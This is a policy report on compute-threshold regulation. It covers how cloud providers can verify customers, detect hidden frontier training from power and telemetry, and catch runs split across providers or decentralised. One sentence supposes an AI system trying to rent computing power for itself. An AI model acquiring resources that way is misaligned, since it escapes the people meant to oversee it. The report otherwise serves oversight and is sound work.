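Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In a 2024 paper that Ansari quotes, Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is poorly understood and changing fast, so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted" and will probably not reduce risk. One of Hooker's objections is that computation added by users after training can change a model's risk without changing its training compute. Ansari, citing other work, adds that distillation and the reuse of existing models can keep a capable model below a threshold, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

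Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and cite Hooker in support. But they disagree with Hooker about the purpose of a threshold. They think it should be an initial filter that selects models for notification and testing, while the test results determine what safeguards a developer needs. They argue that Hooker overlooks this role and misdescribes the laws that already use thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to evaluate it and assess its risks. Regulators in other fields also use initial filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site more closely only if it does.

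This reply works well for models that cross the threshold but pose little risk, since the developer loses only some time and money on tests that find nothing alarming. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler would leave some of those models to other laws and, if compute became a worse guide to risk, would add further measures such as capability tests or user numbers. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest where no other rule covers dangerous models below the threshold.

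Recent models provide evidence for both sides. GPT-6 Astra has the highest published training compute estimate and is among the most capable models available, as Heim and Koessler would expect. Its estimate is more than nine times the 10²⁶ threshold, so even a poor calculation would have put it above the threshold. GPT-5 fits Hooker's argument better, since it was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller final training run. Ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order, but a regulator that used compute only to decide which models to test could have selected both.

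GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, is a more serious problem for thresholds. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it worked out flaws in Firefox from security patches that had not yet reached users, and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Z.ai spent about $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, less than a twentieth of OpenAI's spending in 2024, though its budget may have grown since. A provider might well have flagged a developer of that size, but would not have noticed the attacks, because $1,000 buys only about 500 H100-hours at $2 each.

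Epoch AI concluded from trends up to 2025 that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available within a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. A threshold near the frontier can therefore give a government some months to test a new capability and prepare for it, but it can't keep the capability from people who never rent a large cluster. Those months are enough for Heim and Koessler's filter, but a policy meant to contain the capability would need much longer.

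Outsiders can't properly test the link between compute and capability in the newest models. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no estimate of training compute, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November 2026, yet none of the seven models with the highest published compute estimates comes from Anthropic. Either Fable took less compute than those models or nobody outside the company has a good estimate. Anthropic's cloud providers could put an upper limit on Fable's training compute, but Anthropic rents so much compute that this limit would probably be many times too high.

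## Checking a flagged customer without reading code or data

The provider cannot tell from chip-hours what a flagged customer did with its chips, so it has to look for other evidence. It can compare the bill with the contract, check who the customer is, ask what the chips are for, and measure how the machines behave. If doubts remain, it can ask the customer for proof or refer the case to a regulator. The easiest and least intrusive checks come first because many flags will have an innocent explanation, such as serving a popular product or running many small experiments.

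### Contract, identity and purpose

The contract and the provider's own records are sometimes enough to close a case before anyone contacts the customer, because they show that the hours could not have belonged to one large run. For example, the customer may have held its chips in separate small clusters or never switched on chips it had reserved. A bill that matches the contract is not enough, because a customer that ordered 20,000 chips on one network and used all of them could still have trained a frontier model.

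The provider then checks the customer's identity. Egan and Heim adapted a list of possible requirements from banking rules.

| What the provider establishes | Details |
| --- | --- |
| The company | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, articles of association, tax number, directors, senior managers and board members |
| Key personnel and beneficial owners | Full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses, government identity numbers |
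| Purpose | A high-level account of what the computing is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it |
| Signs of high risk | A place on US sanctions or export-control lists, strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, a request for far more compute than leading models need |
| Records | Each decision to supply or refuse compute above the threshold |

A legitimate company can easily supply most of this information, since its bank will already have asked for it. The provider compares the answers with domestic and foreign government registries. If a well-funded customer seems to be hiding its identity, Heim and colleagues suggest the checks that banks use for high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the company and its owners. These checks are practical only because few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run. Egan and Heim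 also want the provider to confirm that a legal entity is behind the account, in case an AI system tries to rent computing power for itself.

If the provider's only duty is to keep restricted organisations off its chips, it can stop checking after a clean result. If the duty also covers large training runs, the provider knows who the customer is but still has to find out what the customer ran on the chips.

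The provider can simply ask a flagged customer whether it is training a frontier model. If the customer says yes, the provider only needs to confirm that it has met its legal duties. Heim and colleagues suggest asking for proof that the customer has notified the government of the run. With that proof, the provider can close the case, so an honest frontier developer should be among the easiest customers to deal with.

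If a flagged customer says it is serving users, the provider can ask how many active weights its model has and roughly how many tokens the model processes each month. Counting two operations per active weight per token, the provider can then check whether the stated workload would account for the chip-hours billed. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, so a customer would need to explain why a supposedly busy chatbot has almost no outside traffic. If the hours, workload and traffic all agree, the provider could reasonably close a low-risk case without further checks. For a customer with tens of thousands of chips on one network, the provider would be wise to check the declaration against measurements from the machines as well.

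### How training and inference look from outside

Training works backwards through the network as well as forwards, so it uses about three times as much energy as running the model forward over the same text. Each training step ends with an update of the weights. This update mostly moves data in and out of memory and involves little calculation, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

In a large cluster, power draw falls by about 30% while the chips exchange results and rises again when they resume calculating. Because the chips work in step, the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

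Inference has no such shared rhythm. Serving software constantly adds new requests to a batch and removes finished ones, so power draw fluctuates irregularly. The chips' behaviour also changes within each request, because reading the prompt depends mainly on computing speed, while writing the answer depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

Network traffic is another clue. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant level, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside world. A service with many users, by contrast, constantly receives requests and sends answers.

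A single reading can make other workloads look like training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured how many operations a chip performed for each byte it fetched from memory. Of 286 inference and other non-training set-ups, 101 fell within the range typical of training. A provider therefore needs to see how the readings change over time.

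### A four-step process for classifying workloads

Heim and colleagues describe a four-step process for using such measurements, with three steps before any customer is flagged. The first is to draw up the short list of hardware configurations suited to frontier training. Second, the provider collects measurements from known jobs on each configuration. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data. Third, the provider uses the measurements to set technical limits that separate one type of work from another, or to train a machine-learning classifier to do so, and tests the result.

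The fourth step applies to any customer that uses or requests one of the listed configurations. The provider verifies the customer's identity, collects a declaration, compares it with the classifier's output, and investigates further if that output is inconclusive.

Collecting the known jobs is probably the hardest part. No provider would run a frontier-scale training job just to record it, so providers would need simulations or recordings from customers that openly train large models. A provider that has never hosted such a customer would have to get data from a competitor or extrapolate from much smaller jobs.

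### What the experiments found

Early evidence came from a research computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs, covering ten neural network models and more than 17,000 recordings of GPU activity. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data reached 95% accuracy, but the task was to tell ten model designs apart, not to tell training from inference. They also point out that the researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, so real customers' work would be more varied. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

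Rahman and Tajdari studied whether a provider could tell if a chip is training an AI model. They completed 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200. 867 runs were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they read nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Reading these measurements does not noticeably slow the customer's job.

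Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings at a time. When they left one chip model out of its training data, it was still more than 99% accurate on undisguised work on that chip. This is encouraging because providers replace their chips every few years.

The experiment used about 117 GPU-hours in total and at most eight chips in one machine, whereas a run of 10²⁶ operations takes tens of millions of chip-hours on thousands of connected machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large-scale training to remain distinctive because the machines have to communicate so much, but they have not tested this. They also did not test chips from Google or Amazon, or inference for many users at once. The lack of a test on inference for many users is a serious gap for a cloud provider, because such inference is the most likely innocent explanation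 for a flag. Their list of training runs also doesn't include reinforcement learning, much of which is inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads from the current a chip drew rather than from the chip's own readings. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training.

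A provider that rents chips to outside customers usually controls the software that reads the chips' measurements, so it may not need such a probe. The probe would be more useful where a developer runs its own data centre and could alter the readings. An inspector would have to install the probe on site and protect it from tampering.

#### Checking a specific declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that needs no examples of training. It learned only from the declared work and flagged anything different. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, all on one H200 with a small model of 168 million weights. Over 23.4 hours of recordings, which also included training and non-AI work, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8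 hours of declared work. The chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy service is still uncertain.

This method works well with a customer's declaration, but an alarm means only that the chip did something the customer had not declared. Non-AI work set off the alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts an investigation but does not show that anyone broke the rules.

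The provider would also need good recordings of every declared type of work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it. In a separate check, a detector based on one short session flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. A customer that serves one model could probably supply enough recordings, but a research company that changes its jobs every week would set off alarms constantly.

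Kimpson also took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tested them on new recordings from the same type of chip. One misclassified every window of prompt reading as training, while the other misclassified only 2.4% of them. A classifier that is accurate in one set of experiments may therefore be inaccurate in another, even on the same type of chip.

#### Measuring a whole data centre

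In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training in a whole facility's power draw. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so their method tracks it through successive 16-second sections. Over five minutes, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An ordinary test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The method needs a power meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second.

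These results come entirely from simulated data. The simulated training power follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference simulation themselves and did not check it against a real data centre. They also warn that some innocent work has a rhythm similar to training, including large batches of offline inference and groups of servers that only process prompts. Energy storage, which data centres may install to protect the power grid from sudden swings, could also hide the rhythm from a meter at the building's supply. The provider could avoid this by placing the meter between the storage and the chips.

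Power draw is much less useful for measuring the amount of computation than for identifying its type, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work the power readings of A100 chips would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chips could have done in the same period using the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because undeclared work might use a faster format. The figure fell to about 6% when the checker could re-run the declared work and had other information about the chips. Chip-hours are therefore still the better guide to the amount of work.

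All these methods become less accurate when a customer deliberately disguises its work.

### Why an accurate classifier can raise mostly false flags

Suppose a provider screens 500 customers, 10 of whom are running frontier training. These counts are invented, but the error rates come from Rahman and Tajdari. Their classifier caught 98.9% of the training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training (its false-positive rate).

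| | Customers | Share flagged | Flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running frontier training | 10 | 98.9% | About 10 |
| Not training | 490 | 3.06% | About 15 |
| Total | 500 | | About 25 |

Only about 40% of the provider's flags would be correct. In the experiment, 97% of the runs the classifier labeled as training were labeled correctly, because most of the runs were training. But the provider has 49 customers who are not training for every frontier developer, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

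The example's assumption that the other 490 customers do no training also favors the classifier. If 100 of them trained small models, the classifier would correctly label about 99 of them as training, and the provider would have about 121 flags for its 10 frontier runs. The provider would then need the cluster size and the traffic between machines to tell the large runs from the small ones. Applying the classifier only to customers who have crossed a compute threshold would exclude many of those training small models.

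The error rates are also for 30-second windows of data, but the example applies them to whole customers. A month contains 86,400 such windows, so at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, an innocent customer's chip would produce about 2,600 windows that look like training. A provider that acted on single windows would soon flag every customer. It could instead flag a customer only if most windows over several days looked like training, which would remove random errors. This would not help a customer whose ordinary work always resembles training, such as a company that runs large batches of offline inference.

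Kimpson and colleagues show that combining windows greatly reduces false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their five-minute test would raise about three false alarms a day at each site. A running test that combined the evidence from each day's windows raised three in 2,000 simulated days. Real errors may be more persistent than simulated ones, so a provider would have to repeat the test on its own sites.

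Measurements can therefore close a case if they agree with the declaration over a long period. If they disagree, the provider should ask the customer why, since it may have changed its product or forgotten to mention a job. Suspending the account at once would be a costly mistake if the flag were false. Losing the use of 20,000 chips for a day would cost nearly $1 million at $2 per chip-hour.

### Asking the customer for proof

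If the declaration and the measurements still disagree, the customer may be able to prove what it ran without showing the provider its code. The most developed technology for this is confidential computing, which encrypts a job's memory and the links between chips. The hardware also produces a signed record of the loaded software, called an attestation, which an outsider can check against the chip maker's keys.

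Confidential computing can help a provider if it comes with an attestation, but without one it only makes the customer's work harder to see. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that it disables detailed profiling of the software running on the chip. Confidential computing does not increase power draw, so a provider could probably still use a power meter.

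With an attestation, the customer could prove specific facts. Ansari's examples are that training compute stayed below a threshold, that the developer ran a particular safety test, or that it did not use a prohibited dataset. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that does some of this on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. It calculates digital fingerprints of the data, the model and the results, and combines them with attestations from the processor and the GPU. A regulator can check the signed result without seeing the data or the model. The prototype slowed common tasks by less than 11%.

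Such a proof covers only the job it describes, and a customer could have run something else on its other chips. To close a case, the proofs have to cover enough of the billed chip-hours that the rest would be too few for a large training run. Suppose the provider flagged a customer for 60 million H100-hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs at least 23 million, so the customer would have to account for more than 37 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes similar accounting for whole data centres, in which hours that a checker had verified by other means would also count.

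Confidential computing is not yet ready to provide such proofs for a frontier run. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that it did not yet support jobs on more than one GPU. Asad and Grunseid have since run it on eight B200s in one machine, where it slowed inference by about 1% to 3% when well configured and training by 10% to 13%. They work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in showing that the technology is practical. They did not measure traffic between machines, which a frontier run depends on, or test whether the protection was secure.

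The cost could also deter developers. If the same slowdown applied to a run of 70 million chip-hours, the developer would need another 7 to 9 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million to $18 million at $2 each. The true cost could be higher, because almost all the training slowdown came from encrypting traffic between chips, and a large cluster has far more of that traffic.

The hardware also has a weakness. Recent designs have traded some resistance to physical attack for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between cryptography and AI. This matters less when the customer is remote and the provider guards the building, but much more when a developer runs its own chips, because the company that has to provide the proof then has physical access to the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues left physical attacks out of their security analysis.

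Two other options may suit some customers better. A checker could re-run a sample of the declared work, but the customer would have to hand over code and data, so both sides would need a data centre they trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". It also suggests limiting how much data can pass in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth to receive prompts and send answers, so it could serve users but not take part efficiently in a large training run. A customer that says it only runs inference could accept such a limit for future work without revealing anything about its model. The limit could not show what the customer had done before, so it would not resolve a question about past use.

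### Referring the case to a regulator

A provider should refer a case to the regulator when the customer cannot or will not resolve an important doubt. It should refer some cases much earlier. Egan and Heim would require providers to report customers that match a government-defined high-risk profile, such as a company with an owner on an export-control list. They would not require a report on every customer that crosses the threshold. Privacy and surveillance laws limit what the provider can tell the regulator.

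The referral should separate what the provider knows from what it has inferred. The provider has records of the chip-hours, the chip type and the customer's answers, but a classifier's label is an estimate with a known error rate. If the referral says only "training", the regulator might treat a 40% chance that the customer was training a model as a confirmed finding.

While the regulator investigates, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could slow the customer's access or limit the workload, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. They would keep verification separate from enforcement, since a government may have other evidence and may choose a penalty other than cutting off access to the chips. The regulator can close the case if it finds that the developer has already reported the run or had no duty to report it. Otherwise, it can use whatever legal powers it has to demand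 documents, code or interviews that the provider could not demand.

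## Training that one provider's totals can miss

A provider can flag a customer only if enough of the customer's computing appears in the provider's records. A developer that spreads its work over several providers, or combines distant sites into one run, may never reach the threshold with any one provider. If a developer owns its data centres, nobody outside the company holds the records.

### Splitting work between accounts and providers

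US banks faced a similar problem with large cash transactions, which they have had to report since the early 1970s. The threshold is still $10,000 in a day. Some customers avoided the report by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. In response, the government requires banks to add up all the cash transactions they know one customer has made in a day. In 1986 Congress also made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. Banks must also report suspicious patterns below $10,000, and all the reports go to one office in the US Treasury, which can compare them across banks.

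Researchers call the equivalent practice with AI chips compute structuring. Heim and colleagues think a provider could fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres, because it holds all the records. Work split between providers is harder to detect.

A developer can split its chip-hours among several providers without trying to hide anything. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main cloud suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Cloud companies also rent from one another. Microsoft, for example, gets some of its capacity from smaller clouds and rents it on to its customers. The smaller cloud's records would list Microsoft as the customer, and the same chip-hours would appear again in Microsoft's records. A regulator that added up providers' totals would have to remove these duplicates and trace each chip-hour to its final user.

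### Would a hidden run need more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a threshold set just above the training compute of the current generation of models would make it impractical to split a run among providers. They considered 10²⁶ operations to be such a threshold. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last, so a next-generation run would take about 10²⁷ operations. The developer would have to divide it among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold with each. Heim and colleagues thought it would be very hard to find that many providers with enough capacity, and harder still to use them all unnoticed.

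The argument still holds for the largest runs. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, estimated at 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, would need ten providers to stay hidden. But a run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations would need only three, and better training methods keep improving what a run of that size can achieve. The argument is therefore much stronger for a hidden run at the frontier than for one a year or two behind it.

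The number of providers is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because ownership of AI chips is concentrated. At least ten companies rent them out, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX, Lambda, FluidStack, Alibaba and Tencent. But according to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of these except Meta, which has no cloud business, are established cloud providers. The market may be broadening, however. Nvidia reported that customers outside its five largest led the growth in its data-centre sales in the quarter to January 2026.

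Each provider would need to supply about 10,800 H100s for nine months, at 40% utilisation, to perform 10²⁶ operations. There are easily enough chips outside the five largest owners. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, and thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users. If so, the world had more than 12 million H100-equivalents, and the smaller owners held over 3.5 million of them, enough for more than 300 shares of 10,800. Many of those chips belong to companies that do not rent them out, and nobody has published a full breakdown of the rest. The practical difficulty is finding more than ten sellers that each have a large, well-connected cluster to spare while chips are scarce.

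Splitting a run across providers is harder if each provider starts its checks below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If checks start at 50% of the threshold, a developer would need more than 20 providers to keep a run of 10²⁷ operations from triggering any of them. Providers can also make splitting harder by using cautious assumptions to estimate operations from chip-hours. A run of 10²⁷ operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation takes about 700 million H100-hours. A provider that assumes 8-bit training at 60% utilisation would count 10²⁶ operations after 23 million H100-hours, so the developer would need about 30 providers. Checks triggered by a customer's rate of use can flag the customer even earlier.

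These warnings would lead to checks on only one part of the run, and the provider might accept an innocent explanation. As a simple improvement, providers could ask every large customer to sign a statement saying whether it is using other providers for the same project. A dishonest customer could lie, but the false statement would give a regulator something to penalise, much as the law against structuring does in banking.

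### Combining providers' records

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a procedure for finding split runs. It starts by comparing each of a customer's jobs with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. The limit on total operations is deliberately low so that the parts of a split run still exceed it. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

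The procedure then checks every possible period for combinations of these jobs. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined operations exceed the legal threshold, or the combined rate exceeds a separate limit, the customer is due for an inspection. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job would not help much, because a customer can add false activity but can't remove the computation that training requires.

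Their conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the main measurements of each job without reading code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of names.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

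Seferis and Fist set the time limit to make secret training take three years or more, by which time the model would be well behind the frontier. They do not expect to make such training impossible. The time limit is probably the safest of their assumptions, since Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is nine months. The assumption fits a commercial developer better than a government or criminal group that would be satisfied with an older capability.

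The rate limit would have to be low to achieve that aim. A customer can perform 10²⁶ operations in three years with about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation, so the procedure would have to flag anyone using more than that. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they expect few customers to operate at frontier scale. But 2,700 H100s is a quarter of what a customer would need to reach 10²⁶ operations in nine months, and many companies that rent that many chips will have no plans to train a frontier model.

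The number of providers matters less than Seferis and Fist's first assumption suggests, and they say the exact figure is not significant. A central body could combine reports from thirty companies just as well as from ten, but it would miss the chip-hours at any provider that did not report, including one in a country outside the scheme.

A more serious weakness is that the procedure would treat two companies with the same hidden owner as separate customers. Heim and colleagues warn that AI tools could make identity and business documents easier to forge.

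The United States has not yet built the identification and reporting system assumed here. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that US cloud providers had no binding duty to verify who their customers are or share that information with the government. Providers probably know a lot about their largest customers anyway, but CNAS considers this informal knowledge insufficient. A bill in Congress could lead to a duty to verify buyers and end users, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Reporting to a central body would be legally safer than sharing information directly with competitors, which antitrust law may restrict.

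Seferis and Fist reasoned through possible cases but did not test the procedure on real or simulated records. They left most of the limits for others to set, so nobody yet knows how many false flags it would raise. They also said it would fail if parts of a run trained side by side while exchanging almost no data. They thought this unlikely at the frontier because the experiments they knew of had used only four servers with eight chips each and models of up to a billion weights.

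### Training across distant sites

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed from decentralised training, which policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across data centres in different places. In decentralised training, many contributors supply chips and no central organisation coordinates them.

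Distributed training may make it easier for large developers to find enough power, because they can spread the demand over several sites. The largest runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the sites were. Some frontier models are still trained at a single site, including OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra.

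If all the sites belong to one provider, distributed training does not change the customer's total, but it makes it less safe to assume that a customer with only small clusters could not have completed a large run. The provider therefore also has to check whether the sites exchanged data. If the sites belong to different providers, each provider's total includes only part of the training, as with any other split run.

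Decentralised training is harder to fit into a customer-based scheme, because no single customer is responsible for the whole run. The largest such run reported by March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors trained it over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join or leave, and each contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Agora* (2026) describes another project that is also open to anyone.

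Each contributor to Covenant-72B trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before sharing the accumulated changes, whereas the chips in a conventional run combine results after every step. Contributors sent only the largest changes, heavily compressed, which reduced each exchange from about 290 gigabytes to 2 gigabytes per contributor, according to Lidin and colleagues. Because the exchanges were also less frequent, each contributor sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had shared every change at full precision after every step.

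The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet and two trained conventionally. The operation counts assume six operations per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Training | Weights (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations | MMLU score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
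| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | Over the internet | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | Conventional | 65 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Conventional | 70 | 2.0 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, but lower on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet. Still, the scores suggest that training this way does not have to ruin a model of this size.

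The run was still tiny by frontier standards. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 2,000 times as much computation. At 40% utilisation, the run's 4.8 × 10²³ operations take about 330,000 H100-hours, which is far below the usual thresholds even if one provider had hosted all of it. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, from 2024, but frontier runs have also been growing four- to fivefold a year, so decentralised training has not clearly been catching up. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful technique that decentralised projects develop.

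Seferis and Fist argued that, at frontier scale, a thousandfold reduction in traffic would still leave a lot of data for a provider to notice. Covenant-72B's training reduced traffic by more than that, and the model is at least 72 times the size of those in the experiments they considered. The amount of data alone is therefore a weaker sign of training than they expected. Kryś and colleagues suggest also looking at which addresses the machines communicate with, but this works poorly unless providers share information. They think developers could probably mask the pattern of communication too.

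One proposed remedy is to register much smaller clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses a draft international agreement under which owners would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI wants such an agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. Eight B200s have the 8-bit speed of about 18 H100s, so Covenant-72B's contributors would have had to register. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid such requirements. A limit of 16 H100s would also cover anyone with three ordinary eight-chip servers. That may be reasonable for a treaty that halts AI development, but it is excessive for a scheme meant only to question frontier developers.

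For now, open projects are easier to find than their design suggests, because they recruit contributors in public. Covenant-72B also relied on some central services. Its contributors uploaded their changes to storage run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and a validator chose which ones to use. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although some developers wanted to build one.

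### Developers that own their data centres

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use chips their parent companies own. By Epoch AI's central estimates, these three accounted for about half of the computing power that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025. That share could grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, are both reportedly interested in owning some.

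A company that uses its own chips still keeps allocation records, because its teams compete for capacity, but no customer pays from those records and no outside supplier maintains them. Billing data is hard to falsify mainly because the customer doesn't control it, so a company that acts as its own provider lacks that protection. Heim and colleagues say a close partnership between a developer and its cloud provider creates similar incentives to misreport, since both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes, inspections and possibly licences for providers.

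#### Audits and chip registries

An outside auditor could compare the company's allocation records with its chip purchases and electricity use. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on how to organise this, based on seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their strictest model for AI combines a legal mandate with audits, in-person inspections and penalties, and they expect it to achieve high compliance but place a heavy burden on companies. They rate likely compliance with an industry-run certification scheme as medium to low. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the security of AI developers rather than compute reporting, but a regulator would face the same choice between reliable enforcement and a lighter burden on companies.

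The auditor also needs to know how many chips the company has. A chip registry, in which companies must report every sale and transfer of advanced chips, would provide an independent figure. The auditor could then immediately rule out small owners, because a company with fewer than about 3,600 H100-equivalents could not perform 10²⁶ operations in nine months, even with 8-bit training at 60% utilisation.

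For a large owner, the registry gives the auditor a total to account for. A company with 100,000 H100s has about 650 million chip-hours available over nine months. Since 23 million can be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the auditor would have to account for more than 96% of the hours to rule out such a run. For a company with SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100-equivalents, the share is over 99%. Idle chips alone could make up more than the remaining few percent, so the auditor would also need evidence, such as power readings, that those chips were idle.

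A registry would need to record resales, because one that recorded only the first sale would often list the wrong owner. Chip makers often deliver to companies that assemble servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre.

#### Independent estimates of ownership

Researchers can estimate who owns AI chips without access to company records. Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold. It then uses Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the owners' capital spending to estimate each owner's share. Researchers can also check different sources against one another. For 2024, analysts' figures imply that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000 of that year's generation of chips, which would be about 12.5% of the 2.7 million that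 Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold, but it never confirmed that it bought them.

The estimates cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but they leave a significant minority of the world's AI compute in an "Other" category. They don't include chips smuggled into China or show where chips are located. Epoch AI separately tracks large data centres, but only those holding a minority of global AI compute. The ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, so they don't show how much compute a particular developer uses.

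Outside estimates are too uncertain to check a company's declaration closely. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind's use runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest of the five, at 551,000 to 700,000, but even that spans 149,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about ten days at 40% utilisation. Outside estimates could expose a company that concealed most of its chips, but not one that left a single large cluster out of its declaration.

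#### Whistleblowers

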